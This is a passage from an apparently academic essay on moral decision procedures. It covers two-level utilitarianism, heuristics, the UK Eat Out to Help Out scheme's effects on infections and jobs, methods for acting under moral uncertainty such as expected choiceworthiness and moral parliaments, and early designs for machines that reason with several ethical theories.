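Bales replied that practical objections count against utilitarianism as a decision procedure but not as a standard of rightness. In the beer game, a player who tried to calculate the best orders every week would soon give up, but that wouldn't change which orders cost least.

This reply protects the theory but gives up single-theory calculation as a way of deciding. A utilitarian who relies on Bales can agree with the critics that people often shouldn't decide this way, but then has to say how they should decide instead.

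The most detailed answer is two-level utilitarianism, which the British philosopher R. M. Hare set out in *Moral Thinking* (1981). At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles, such as keeping promises and not injuring others. At the critical level, they use utilitarian reasoning to choose those principles and to settle conflicts between them. Hare imagined an "archangel" with unlimited knowledge and no bias, who could reason critically all the time, and a "prole" who could never do so. Real people are somewhere in between. Dana should normally keep her promises without calculating, but when a promise conflicts with her neighbour's need, she may have to think critically.

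Hare's principles look much like Ross's duties, but Ross thought the duties were basic, while Hare thought the principles were justified by the good that comes from people accepting them. Bernard Williams, another British philosopher, doubted that one person could take both attitudes. To be a loyal friend, Dana has to care about her friend for his own sake, but at the critical level she sees her loyalty as a means of producing welfare.

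The American philosopher Peter Railton tried to show that the two attitudes are compatible in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984). He describes Juan, who makes an extra trip to see his wife Linda because she is unhappy. The fare might have done more good as a donation for a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton accepts that the trip may therefore be wrong. But Juan may still do more good over his lifetime as a devoted husband than if he weighed every visit against a donation. A "sophisticated consequentialist" is committed to a life that does good but not to any particular way of making decisions. Such a person acts out of love or habit and would try to change if another way of living turned out to do more good.

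Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist, gives a different reason for using simple rules. He argues that they can lead to better results than trying to find the best option, even when calculation takes no time or effort. One of his favourite examples is a 2009 study in which Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared 14 methods of choosing investments with putting an equal amount in each investment. None of the 14 was consistently better across seven sets of data. The methods had to estimate future returns from past ones, and errors in the estimates cancelled out the gains from optimising. The researchers calculated that, with 25 investments, a standard method would need about 3,000 months of data to beat the equal split.

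A simple rule works well only in suitable conditions. The players who ignored beer already on order were also following a simple rule, which would have worked well enough if deliveries had been immediate. Gigerenzer makes the same point about moral rules with the example of a German police battalion that received orders in 1942 to kill the Jews of Józefów in Poland. The commander allowed the men to refuse, but only about a dozen of some 500 stepped forward to do so. Gigerenzer suggests that many of the others followed the rule "don't break ranks", which in ordinary life helps people cooperate.

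### How could anyone check the rules?

If people can't apply the utilitarian standard to each act, they might still apply it to rules. John Stuart Mill suggested this in *Utilitarianism* (1861), pointing out that sailors navigate with tables that astronomers calculated before the voyage. The liver score works similarly. Its designers simulated rival rules on past records and counted deaths after introducing the one they chose. A rule applied to thousands of cases provides more evidence than a single decision about where to build an airport.

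The beer game also supports Mill's suggestion. Sterman couldn't calculate the lowest possible cost, but he showed that a simple rule cost far less than the players' own decisions. A standard can therefore help people choose between rules even if nobody can work out the best act.

But Sterman had a complete model of the game, and astronomers could compare their tables with the sky. Nobody has a comparable check on a rule against employing children. To estimate its total effect on welfare, someone would have to predict how families, employers and governments would adapt if it became widespread, which can be harder than predicting the effects of one dismissal. Hare could reply that people do critical thinking when they have time to gather facts. More time helps people who would otherwise decide in haste, but it helps less when nobody has the facts, and it would never reveal the distant effects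 that worried Lenman.

Railton's sophisticated consequentialist also has to notice when a way of living is doing harm and find out why. Sterman's players noticed their terrible results but blamed the customers. A player who then tried to forecast demand better would have kept the habit that caused the trouble. Railton's analogy is a tennis player who will win more often by thinking less about winning. The tennis player can test this within a few matches, but Juan can't compare his marriage with the other lives he might have led.

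Suppose one utilitarian supports an immediate ban on child labour, another supports a gradual one, and the evidence doesn't show which would produce more welfare. The utilitarian standard may favour one of the bans, but it gives neither person a reason to change their mind. If both remain confident, a pluralist will suspect that they are relying on other convictions, such as that children have rights or that families must be able to support themselves. The utilitarians can reply that these convictions come from long experience of what harms people, so they are evidence about welfare. The utilitarians would then need a reason to think that experience has favoured rules that are good for everyone, not just for the people with the power to teach those rules.

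Some rules fail so badly that people can see it without forecasting the consequences or calculating total welfare precisely. Anyone who cares about welfare can tell that "don't break ranks" was a terrible rule to follow at Józefów. But the killings just as clearly violate Ross's duty not to injure others, so clear cases like this can't show that good rules are good because they promote welfare.

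## Eat Out to Help Out: how a government divides a moral question

The beer game's players could not see what their teammates were doing, but they all wanted the lowest cost for the team. Government departments often have different aims as well as different information. In August 2020, five months into Britain's Covid-19 epidemic, the Treasury subsidised restaurant meals while health officials were trying to limit indoor contact.

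Eat Out to Help Out halved the price of food and soft drinks for people eating in, with a maximum discount of £10 each. It ran every Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday from 3 to 31 August, and people could use it as often as they liked. Restaurants claimed the discounts back from HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority. They claimed £849 million for more than 160 million meals, although the Treasury had expected to spend about £500 million. HMRC's chief executive later estimated fraud and error at £70 million.

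### The question the Treasury asked

The Treasury explained its reasons in *The Eat Out To Help Out Scheme and VAT Relief For Hospitality* (2026), a statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. Pubs and restaurants had employed about two million people, many of them young, female, part-time and badly paid. By the end of June 2020, employers had put 83 per cent of these workers on furlough, under which the state paid most of their wages. Restaurants could reopen on 4 July, but distancing rules would limit them to about 60 per cent of capacity, and many would lose money at that level. In a June poll, 34 per cent of people said they would be willing to go to a pub or restaurant and 52 per cent said they would not.

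Rishi Sunak, the chancellor, asked his officials how to get people to "break their lockdown habits". They looked at vouchers and prepaid cards but could not deliver either safely by August. They consulted HMRC, card companies and a restaurant expert, and Sunak asked behavioural scientists how large the discount should be.

They did not consult the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), the government's main source of scientific advice on the virus, and nobody assessed how the scheme might affect transmission. The Treasury told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that other parts of government had already decided which distancing rules made restaurants safe, and that SAGE's remit did not include economic support. But those rules set the conditions in each restaurant and did not limit how many people went out to eat, which the Treasury wanted to increase.

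Others in government had little chance to object before the announcement. The prime minister's office received drafts on 3 and 5 July, and Sunak briefed the Cabinet shortly before he announced the scheme on 8 July. Ministers usually keep tax and spending announcements secret until the last moment, and the Treasury also wanted to give fraudsters less time to prepare. According to openDemocracy, witnesses told the inquiry that nobody had consulted Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer, or Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser. Trust the Evidence's *The Hallett Inquiry update* reports that Vallance told the inquiry anyone could have seen that the scheme would help the virus spread. Sunak did not recall anyone expressing concerns at ministers' meetings, and the Treasury found none in its records.

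These accounts are compatible before 8 July, since advisers cannot object to a plan they have not seen. But 26 days passed between the announcement and the first discounted meal, and any of them could have raised the matter during that time.

The head of HMRC asked Sunak for a written order to proceed because he could not show that the scheme was good value for money, and Sunak gave it. Civil service rules require that step when spending may be wasteful, but no similar rule required anyone to ask about infections.

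Baroness Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, reported on these decisions in its *Module 2 Report* in November 2025. She found that ministers had devised the scheme without scientific advice and that it had undermined public health messages. She also recognised how hard the choices were, writing that there was "often no right answer or good outcome".

### How many infections?

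In *Subsidising the Spread of COVID-19*, Fetzer (2021) studied weekly case counts in 6,791 small areas of England, each with about 8,300 residents, counting a new cluster whenever an area had more than two new cases in a week. The share of areas with a new cluster rose from 7 per cent in the week before the scheme to 30.6 per cent four weeks later.

Most of that rise could have had other causes, so Fetzer compared areas in the same district that had more or fewer participating restaurants per head. New infection clusters had followed similar trends in both kinds of area before the scheme. From about a week after it began, the areas with more participating restaurants had more new clusters, and the gap narrowed after it ended. He estimated that the scheme accounted for 8 to 17 per cent of new infections while it ran.

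He then used the weather as a check. August was unusually wet, and people eat out less in heavy rain. Where it rained hard at lunch and dinner times on discount days, new clusters were about a fifth less common. Rain at other hours, or at mealtimes later in the week, made no clear difference.

This is good evidence that the scheme spread the virus, but the size of the effect is less certain. Fetzer calculated his percentages by comparing areas with more and less exposure to the scheme, and that difference need not equal the difference between having the scheme and not having it. In the rain test, rain at mealtimes from Thursday to Sunday was also associated with fewer clusters in the four weeks before the scheme, which the discount cannot explain.

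Fetzer estimated that the scheme directly caused between 7,759 and 21,824 infections, including those in people who never took a test. If each led to a further half an infection over the following weeks, the total could have reached 69,008. In *Did Eat Out to Help Out spark a second wave?*, Clark objected that the early version of the study relied on a "back of the envelope" calculation. The published version has many more checks, but Fetzer acknowledges that his figure for onward infections does not come from an epidemiological model.

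In a note that HMRC did not publish, its own analysts found "little evidence" that the scheme had raised cases nationally. They compared meals claimed per head with new cases across local authorities in September and October. That was a weak test, because the effect Fetzer found was fading by mid-September and the areas he studied were about a twentieth the size of a local authority.

### How many jobs?

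The UK government's press release *UK diners eat 100 million meals to protect 2 million jobs* thanked diners for protecting 1.8 million jobs. That was the number of people who worked in the industry, so the scheme would have saved that many jobs only if all of them would otherwise have lost theirs.

Researchers at the London School of Economics studied phone-location data and job adverts and found that the scheme had a limited effect (LSE, *Eat Out to Help Out scheme had a limited effect*). Adverts for kitchen and serving jobs rose by 7 to 14 per cent, and the increase lasted a few weeks beyond the scheme. More people went out on discount days, but according to HuffPost UK's *Eat Out To Help Out Had 'Limited Effect' On UK Economy*, this did not continue into September. The researchers had no data on whether employers hired more people. Job adverts may also be a poor measure of a policy meant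 to prevent redundancies, because a restaurant that keeps its waiters has no vacancies to advertise.

The share of participating businesses with staff on furlough fell from 83 per cent to 61 per cent by August. Some of that fall would have happened anyway once restaurants could open. The Treasury has never evaluated the scheme in depth. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) chose not to re-examine it at its hearings on the economic response, so no official body has compared the scheme's effect on jobs with its effect on infections.

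### From restaurants to schools

The scheme affected many people who never used it.

| Stakeholder | What they stood to gain or lose | Department mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant staff | Work, but also more contact with customers | Treasury |
| Restaurant owners | Customers on quiet days | Treasury |
| Diners | Cheap meals and some risk of infection | Treasury |
| Diners' older relatives | Infection passed on by someone else | Health |
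| Hospitals and their patients | More Covid admissions in the autumn | Health |
| Pupils | Schools that could reopen and stay open | Education |

Polling that Fetzer cites found that people aged 18 to 34 made up 41 per cent of the scheme's customers, and that only 17 per cent of people over 55 used the discount. So most of the people who got discounted meals were not those most likely to die of Covid. The Treasury assessed the scheme's effects on disabled people, pregnant women and people shielding at home, but it mainly considered whether they might miss out on the discount.

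English schools were due to reopen fully in September. On 31 July, Whitty warned that the country had probably come close to the limit of what it could reopen. The next day Graham Medley, an epidemiologist on SAGE, suggested that ministers might have to close pubs so that schools could open. The discount began on 3 August.

Restaurants and schools competed because infections grow by multiplication. In an invented example, each infected person infects 0.9 others on average. Extra dining adds 0.1 to that number, and full classrooms add 0.2. The table shows how many people catch the virus in the tenth round of transmission, starting from 1,000 infected people.

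| | Schools closed | Schools open |
|---|---|---|
| No extra dining | 349 | 2,594 |
| Extra dining | 1,000 | 6,192 |

The extra dining adds about 650 infections to that round if schools are closed and about 3,600 if they are open. A Treasury official estimating the harm done by a restaurant meal would first have had to ask the education department about its plans for schools.

The discount ended just as English schools went back, and the extra dining mostly ended with it. The scheme was meant to restore the habit of eating out, and its failure to do that limited the damage. It still left more people infected at the start of September. If the scheme caused 11 per cent of those infections, Fetzer's central estimate, and infections then doubled every two weeks, the second wave would have reached any given level a little over two days sooner than without the scheme. At 17 per cent, it would have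 been nearly four days sooner.

This fits the objection in Trust the Evidence's *The Hallett Inquiry* that cases rose sharply only after the scheme had finished and schools had returned. According to the BBC, Sunak also denied that the scheme caused the second wave, while Vallance thought the scheme was "highly likely" to have contributed to deaths. Both can be right, because the scheme could have made a wave that was coming anyway arrive sooner and kill more people.

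Later decisions mattered more than the discount. On 21 September SAGE advised a short national lockdown, but the prime minister, Boris Johnson, did not impose one until 5 November. Hallett found that acting in late September or early October might have shortened or avoided that lockdown. Restaurants had to stop serving meals indoors in November, and in January 2021 schools closed to most pupils for two months. By then, any jobs the discount had saved depended on furlough, which the government had extended.

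### Who was responsible for the whole?

The town council's energy and transport offices each scored only their own proposal and missed the best combination. The British government was divided in a similar way, but its departments also had different aims. The Treasury was responsible for economic growth. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, describes SAGE's advice as "limited to scientific matters". Departments could send observers to SAGE to bring its advice back, but that did not give the scientists a new Treasury plan to review. No joint model of infections and jobs informed the decision, so nobody had figures for the two to compare.

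In its statement, the Treasury said that balancing the government's objectives was ultimately the prime minister's role. Johnson told the inquiry that nobody had presented the scheme to him as adding to the risk. Sunak relied on distancing rules that others had written, HMRC carried out an order, and nobody had asked the scientists. Each of them could say that someone else was responsible for the missing question.

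The American political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the results. Thompson rejected the two usual responses. Blaming whoever is in charge can hold leaders responsible for things they could not have known, and it excuses subordinates. Blaming the whole organisation treats an official who tried to prevent the harm like one who caused it.

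Thompson preferred to ask what each person contributed and what they knew or should have known. By that test, Sunak's ignorance is a poor excuse, because he was encouraging people to gather indoors during an epidemic and could have asked Whitty about it in a day. Johnson had the authority to make sure somebody asked. The advisers bear less responsibility, though they had those 26 days to speak up.

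Judging individuals this way does not make the next government ask the question. By the summer of 2020, the government already had two Covid committees and a joint taskforce. A rule that any policy encouraging people to mix indoors must go to them first would have made it harder for the Treasury to announce one without them. The rule would have caused some delay and increased the risk of leaks, but the scheme was public for almost four weeks before it began.

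### A wicked problem?

Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught planning and design at Berkeley, might have said that the Treasury faced a "wicked problem". Their *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973) introduced the term to a wide audience. Wicked problems have no definitive formulation, no complete list of possible solutions and no point at which the work is finished. Planners also cannot experiment freely, because every attempt affects people's lives and cannot be fully undone. Chess problems, by contrast, are "tame", because everyone can agree on what the problem is and when somebody has solved it.

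How people explain a problem largely determines which solutions they consider. A discount made sense if restaurants were empty because people had lost the habit of eating out, but reducing infections made more sense if people were staying away for fear of the virus. Treasury officials knew about both explanations. They first advised Sunak that testing and tracing would be essential to consumer confidence, but most of their later work was on how to deliver a discount.

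Calling the problem wicked does not help anyone choose between the explanations, and it can make an ordinary mistake look unavoidable. Nick Turnbull and Robert Hoppe argued in *Problematizing 'Wickedness'* (2019) that there is no sharp line between wicked and tame problems. Parts of this problem were fairly tame. Epidemiologists could have given the Treasury a rough range for the extra infections, even if they could not have said how many infections were worth accepting to save a waiter's job.

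### One calculation for health and jobs

A defender of calculation can therefore say that the Treasury calculated too little. On this view, one office should have counted the infections, the jobs and the effects on schools together, using one measure of welfare.

A rough version of this calculation could take Fetzer's highest figure of 69,008 infections and assume that one in 200 of those people died, each losing ten years of healthy life. At £30,000 per healthy year, the most Britain's health service would normally pay, the loss is about £104 million. If the scheme also made restrictions necessary two days sooner, and a week of restrictions cost £1 billion, that adds £286 million, for a total of about £390 million. If saving a job is worth £20,000, the scheme had to save about 19,500 jobs, or 1 per cent of those in the industry, to make up for this harm.

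Doubling the value of a healthy year raises the target to about 24,700 jobs. That change matters much less than not knowing whether the scheme saved 2,000 jobs or 100,000. In this case the calculation depends more on missing facts, which a follower of Ross would also need, than on a disputed moral theory.

A joint office could also have compared the discount with other ways of helping. The Institute for Government's *The Treasury’s attempt to repair Eat Out to Help Out's reputation* points out that the Treasury could have subsidised takeaways or, like Germany, given other financial support. Subsidising takeaways would have done little for waiters. But in a 2020 model by the economist Veronica Guerrieri and colleagues, the best policy is to close the businesses with the most personal contact and fully compensate their workers. Furlough came close to that, and guaranteeing it for longer might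 have protected the same people without filling restaurants. But a longer furlough would have cost more public money and kept people out of work, and some of the jobs might never have come back.

Economists who tried to assess whole lockdowns disagreed much more about values. In *Living with COVID-19* (2020), David Miles and colleagues valued a healthy year of life at £30,000, the health service's figure. Even if Britain's first lockdown had saved 440,000 lives with ten healthy years each, the benefit would have been £132 billion, less than their lowest estimate of the lost output, £200 billion. But the Treasury valued a healthy year at £60,000 in its guidance on appraising policies. Using that figure, the benefit would have been £264 billion, more than the same estimate of lost output.

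The health service's price reflects what it can afford from a fixed budget, while the Treasury's reflects what people would pay to be healthier. Michael Greenstone and Vishan Nigam used a third kind of price for the United States, based on the extra pay that people accept for dangerous work. In *Does Social Distancing Matter?* (2020), they estimated that distancing would save 1.7 million lives, worth about $8 trillion. That is about $4.7 million per life, more than ten times the £300,000 that Miles and colleagues' price gives for ten healthy years.

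The estimate of lost output is also disputable. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson found in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (2020) that visits to American businesses fell by 60 percentage points and that legal restrictions explained only 7 of those points. If most people would have stayed at home anyway, ending a lockdown recovers only a small part of the lost output.

*When to Release the Lockdown?* (2020), by Richard Layard and colleagues, measured the effects of lockdown in wellbeing-years, or WELLBYs, rather than money. One WELLBY is a gain of one point on a 0-to-10 scale of life satisfaction for one person for one year. People in Britain rated their lives at about 7.5 on average, so the paper counted a lost year of life as 7.5 WELLBYs. It put unemployment, loneliness and missed schooling on the same scale. Its rough figures favoured starting to lift the lockdown on 1 June. But counting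 a lost year as 7.5 WELLBYs assumes that a life at 0 is no better than death. If a life at 2 is already no better than death, a lost year counts as only 5.5 WELLBYs, and each death counts for about a quarter less against reopening.

The value of schooling is hard to estimate because most of the harm from missing it comes decades later. Dimitri Christakis and colleagues (2020) estimated that closing American primary schools that year could shorten the pupils' lives by a combined 5.53 million years, with a range of 1.88 million to 10.8 million, because people with less education tend to die younger. They had to assume that missing school shortens lives as much as the past link between education and lifespan suggests. But pupils might catch up, and the link may partly reflect wealth, since richer families tend to have both more education and better health.

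Liberty has no accepted measure. Douglas Allen, a Canadian economist, measured it in *Covid-19 Lockdown Cost/Benefits* by assuming that the average person would give up two months of life to avoid a year of lockdown. For Canada's 38 million people, that comes to more than six million years of life, and he concluded that the lockdowns' costs were about 141 times their benefits. That ratio also depends on his view that lockdowns saved few lives. Allen guessed the two months rather than surveying people, and his method treats liberty as something people enjoy to varying degrees. By this measure, a person who likes staying at home would lose nothing from a lockdown, but someone who thinks people have a right to visit their dying parents would say that the state had restricted that person as much as anyone else.

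Even if everyone agreed on these values, they could still disagree about how to add them up. Maddalena Ferranna and colleagues compared standard cost-benefit analysis with utilitarianism and with prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off. They found that greater concern for the worse off can support either stricter or looser restrictions, depending on whether the virus or the restrictions harmed poorer people more. In Britain, many of the people who served the discounted meals were poor enough that either the virus or the restrictions could hurt them badly.

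## A proposal to calculate across several moral theories

A minister who has read every study of lockdowns may still not know whether to add up welfare as utilitarians do or to give extra weight to people who are badly off. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) propose treating this kind of doubt much like doubt about facts. They say the minister should give each moral theory a probability and choose the option that does best on average across the theories.

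If this works, the minister can decide by calculation without knowing which theory is right. The minister needs to know only how likely each theory is to be right and how the options score under it.

MacAskill and colleagues think most people should be unsure about contested moral questions, because thoughtful and well-informed people disagree about them and nearly everyone is overconfident. In research they cite, people who said they were 98 per cent certain of something were wrong about 30 per cent of the time.

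### Three options for a hospital

The choiceworthiness of an option is the strength of the reasons for choosing it, according to some theory. An option's expected choiceworthiness is its average score across the theories, with each score weighted by the probability of the theory:

expected choiceworthiness = p₁ × (score on theory 1) + p₂ × (score on theory 2) + …

Suppose a council wants a hospital. Under option A, it evicts families to make room for a large one. Under B, it builds a smaller one on land it already owns. Under C, it builds nothing and returns that land to the people an earlier council seized it from. An official thinks utilitarianism is probably true but gives a probability of 0.4 to a theory of rights.

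| Option | Utilitarianism (0.6) | Rights theory (0.4) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: evict and build | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| B: build on council land | 7 | 0 | 4.2 |
| C: return the land | 0 | 5 | 2 |

Under the proposal, the official would choose B. If she followed only the likelier theory, she would choose A, despite a 40 per cent chance that the evictions are a serious wrong.

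Following the likeliest theory also makes the answer depend on how she counts theories. Suppose she divides utilitarianism into two versions, one about pleasure and one about satisfying desires, and gives each a probability of 0.3. The rights theory is now the likeliest, so she switches to C, although both versions of utilitarianism still favour A. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend the rule, would count the two versions as one theory only if she were certain never to face a case where they disagree. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this divides theories so finely that the likeliest one may have a tiny probability. Someone might give utilitarianism 2 per cent and each of 98 versions of prioritarianism 1 per cent. The rule would then require them to follow utilitarianism even where all 98 versions of prioritarianism agree that they shouldn't.

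Choosing the option most likely to be right avoids this trouble, but it still selects A here. It could never select B, because neither theory ranks B first. MacAskill and colleagues defend compromises like B with the case of Susan, a doctor whose patient has one of two equally likely conditions. Each of two drugs cures one condition completely but kills a patient who has the other. A third drug almost cures both. Susan should clearly give the third, though she knows one of the others would be better. They think she should reason the same way if she is unsure whether a chimpanzee's welfare matters.

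### The missing exchange rate

The total of 4.2 for option B beats the others only if a point on the rights theory is worth about as much as a point on utilitarianism. If the official multiplies all the rights scores by a number k, the totals become

A = 6 − 8k, B = 4.2, C = 2k.

A wins if k is below 0.225, B wins between 0.225 and 2.1, and C wins above 2.1.

Neither theory supplies k. A theory's scores can come from comparing gambles, as the officials' scores did in the Mexico City study. The rights scores mean that B is as good as an 80 per cent chance of C and a 20 per cent chance of A. Scores of −200 for A, 0 for B and 50 for C would describe the rights theory equally well. The utilitarian scores mean that B is as good as a 70 per cent chance of A and a 30 per cent chance of C. Each comparison uses only one theory's values, so it can't show how that theory's points compare with the other's.

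One might look for a case that both theories value in the same way and match their scores there. MacAskill and colleagues test this idea on utilitarianism and a form of prioritarianism that values a life at the square root of its length in years. A drug would give Annie nine more years of life. If she is 16, saving her is worth 9 points to the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian. If she is 64, it is still worth 9 to the utilitarian but only √73 − √64, or about 0.54, to the prioritarian. One prioritarian point therefore equals 9 utilitarian points if Annie is 16 and about 16.5 if she is 64.

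Some pairs of theories are easier to match. Two utilitarians who disagree only about whether animals count could match their scores on human welfare. For pairs with no common unit, the philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed rescaling each theory's scores so that the gap between the best and worst options is the same. Andrew Sepielli objected that this is arbitrary, since one could just as well equalise the gap between the best option and the average. MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalise the variance, which is the average squared distance of a theory's scores from their mean. They argue that only this gives each theory influence in proportion to its probability. They accept that nobody can be unfair to a theory, but they think the method should not favour either theory when there is no fact about which theory's stakes are higher.

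In the hospital case, Lockhart's rule gives k = 10 ÷ 25 = 0.4. The variances are 17.6 and 116.7, so equalising them gives k = √(17.6 ÷ 116.7), or about 0.39. B ranks first with both values, and a defender can add that it does so over a more than ninefold range of k, so a rough exchange rate would be enough.

But the rate can change a great deal when the list of options changes. Suppose somebody adds option D, which is to jail any family that objects. It scores 0 on utilitarianism and −100 on the rights theory. Both rules now put k at about 0.1, so A wins and the families are evicted. Nobody wants to choose D, but adding it widens the spread of rights scores so much that eviction looks minor.

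The official could avoid this by equalising the variance over every decision anyone might face, instead of over one list. She would then have to say how much each kind of decision counts towards the variance. MacAskill and colleagues show how much such choices matter by comparing total utilitarianism with average utilitarianism, which values welfare per person. In a world of eight billion people, helping one person barely changes the average, so average utilitarianism has almost no influence there if she matches the two theories in a world with one inhabitant. If she matches them in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people instead, total utilitarianism has almost no influence in the world of eight billion.

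### A small chance of an enormous wrong

Even with a common unit, a theory that hardly anyone believes can determine the result if its stakes are high enough. Suppose the official gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a religious view on which returning the land is worth 10,000 points more than either alternative. That adds 10 to C, which now beats B by about 12 to 4.2. Absolute prohibitions cause a worse problem. If eviction scores minus infinity on some theory, giving that theory any probability above zero rules eviction out. If each option violates some absolute prohibition that might be valid, every total is minus infinity and the calculation can't rank the options.

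Philosophers call this fanaticism, and *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) is named after it. Defenders of expected choiceworthiness point out that tiny probabilities of enormous gains cause the same problem when the uncertainty is about facts, but this doesn't settle what the official should do about the land.

Equalising the variance would keep an improbable theory's influence small, provided its scores are finite. But MacAskill and colleagues want to do that only for theories with no common unit. If two theories do share a unit, equalising their variance would hide that more is at stake according to one of them. The official could also compare median scores instead of averages. But with only two theories, the median is always the score on the more likely one, so she would again evict the families.

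### Votes, delegates and bargains

Voting methods don't need an exchange rate. Under the Borda rule, an option gets a point for every option it beats on a theory, weighted by the theory's probability. A scores 1.2, B scores 1.0 and C scores 0.8, so A wins. MacAskill and colleagues use this rule for theories that can only rank options. They reject it for theories that also specify how much better one option is than another, because it discards that information. In the hospital case, the rule counts the small utilitarian advantage of A over B in the same way as the large advantage of B over A on the rights theory.

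In 2009 the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested imagining a "moral parliament", in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. In this case, the parliament would have 60 utilitarians and 40 rights theorists. Under ordinary majority voting, the utilitarians would win every time. Bostrom therefore has the delegates negotiate as if an option's chance of winning equaled its share of the vote, although the option with the most votes actually wins.

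If all the delegates backed their favourites, they would expect A to be chosen with probability 0.6 and C with probability 0.4. That prospect is worth 6 to the utilitarians and −10 to the rights theorists. B is worth 7 and 0 respectively, so both groups do better by voting for B. This holds whatever k is, because each delegate uses only one theory's scores. But if B scored 5 on utilitarianism instead of 7, the utilitarians would stay with A and win.

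Toby Newberry and Toby Ord developed the idea in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021). One attraction is that delegates can trade across decisions. The rights theorists might support a vaccination campaign in return for a promise of no evictions. The results then depend on which decisions the parliament considers together and who may propose a deal.

Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt examined a more exact version in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, using the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining. For each option, one works out how much each side gains compared with having no deal, then chooses the option with the largest value of

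(gain on utilitarianism)^0.6 × (gain on the rights theory)^0.4.

Multiplying all the rights scores by k multiplies every result by the same amount, so k no longer matters. The outcome depends instead on what happens without a deal. If each side would then get its worst score, 0 for the utilitarians and −20 for the rights theorists, B scores about 10.7 and the others score zero. But if the land goes back to its former owners when talks fail, the rights theorists have no reason to accept anything except C, and if the evictions go ahead, the utilitarians have no reason to accept anything except A. The official cannot determine from either moral theory which fallback to assume.

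### Writing duties as a ranking

All these methods need at least a ranking from each theory, and some need scores. But Ross offered only a list of duties and a considered opinion in each case. Some philosophers reply that any consistent moral view can be "consequentialised", or rewritten as a ranking of outcomes, with the right act being the one that leads to the highest-ranked outcome.

The method is to count the act itself as part of the outcome. Suppose a factory owner must not employ a child, even if doing so would stop five other owners from each employing one. If he ranks outcomes by the number of children employed, he will break the rule. But if he ranks "I employ a child now" below "five other people each employ one", choosing the best outcome means obeying the rule. Other owners need different rankings, since each has to rank his or her own violation lowest.

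Designers need something like this whenever they train a machine with numerical rewards. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) points out that such systems can follow only theories that can be rewritten in terms of outcomes. Its example is a robot that could push one person off a bridge to save several others from drowning. The robot pushes if the expected reward for the rescue exceeds the expected penalty for pushing. A designer who wants it to respect a right not to be pushed has to make the penalty large enough, and so has to know the answer before training begins.

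Some moral views are hard or impossible to rewrite as rankings of outcomes. Campbell Brown argued in *Consequentialize This* (2011) that a theory with genuine dilemmas can't be consequentialised. If Dana has promised to help two friends and does wrong whichever one she helps, no ranking fits, because a ranking of two options always has at least one at the top. Voorhoeve's view about competing claims is also hard to rewrite, because it allows the right choice between two treatments to depend on who else needs help. A ranking could accommodate this by treating "capping teeth while someone was dying" as a different outcome from "capping teeth". But anyone who may redescribe outcomes this freely can fit a ranking to any set of choices, including choices made by tossing a coin.

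A ranking of this kind isn't enough to defend calculation. A follower of Ross has to judge which duty is more pressing before deciding whether eviction ranks below having no hospital, so the ranking records that judgement and can't be used to reach it.

Calculation can do more if the judgements follow a pattern. The Mexico City analysts could score plans that the officials had never judged because the officials' preferences met conditions such as preferential independence. Someone could calculate with Ross's duties if considered opinions about them met similar conditions. Ross gives little reason to expect this, since he thought the importance of a promise varies with the circumstances.

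Calculating expected choiceworthiness also requires knowing how much better one option is than another, which a ranking alone doesn't show. Someone who thinks eviction is absolutely forbidden won't accept a gamble with any chance of it, however small, so the method of comparing gambles gives eviction no finite score.

### Being unsure and being a pluralist

A pluralist who thinks that welfare and rights both matter could also use the hospital table, reading 0.6 and 0.4 as weights instead of probabilities. The sums would be the same but would mean something different. If an argument convinced the unsure official that utilitarianism was true, she would ignore the rights column and evict the families. The pluralist already believes that welfare matters, so an argument for its importance wouldn't remove the rights column from the calculation.

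The unsure official and the pluralist would also see option B differently. The official knows that B isn't the best option on either theory, and chooses it to avoid the risk of something much worse. A pluralist can think that B is simply right. Afterwards, the pluralist may feel that the council still owes something to the people whose land it kept, while the official will think so only if she believes the rights theory.

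Ross and Berlin thought that several considerations really count. They were not torn between theories, so expected choiceworthiness doesn't answer them. The official could treat Ross's view as one more theory and give it a probability of, say, 0.3, but she would still need scores from it, and Ross supplies none. If some theory treats A and B as incomparable, their totals may be incomparable too, even if she gives that theory little credence. MacAskill and colleagues call this "infectious incomparability" and think their approach can deal with it.

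For simplicity, they also mostly assume that the decision-maker knows the consequences of each option. The Treasury didn't know how many jobs its restaurant discount would save, and it couldn't have found out by adding a second moral theory.

### Hal, Carla and the insulin

Early work on giving machines several moral theories often kept the theories separate. Rautenbach and Keet (2020), in *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories*, designed a file format that would let a machine switch between four theories. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) went further by combining models based on different theories.

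*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that plans whole sequences of actions under several moral theories at once. The people who must approve the system rank the theories, and they may rank some equally. The program does not use probabilities for the theories.

The program adapts the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's procedure of hypothetical retrospection, which means imagining how a decision will look from each of its possible results. Suppose a company can either make a beauty product or research a drug with a 50 per cent chance of saving lives. If it makes the beauty product, it will later have reason to regret missing the chance to save lives. If it researches the drug and fails, it will have no such reason, because the risk was worth taking at the time. For each plan, the program adds up these reasons for regret, weighting each by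 the probability of the result in which it arises, and then picks the plan with the lowest total.

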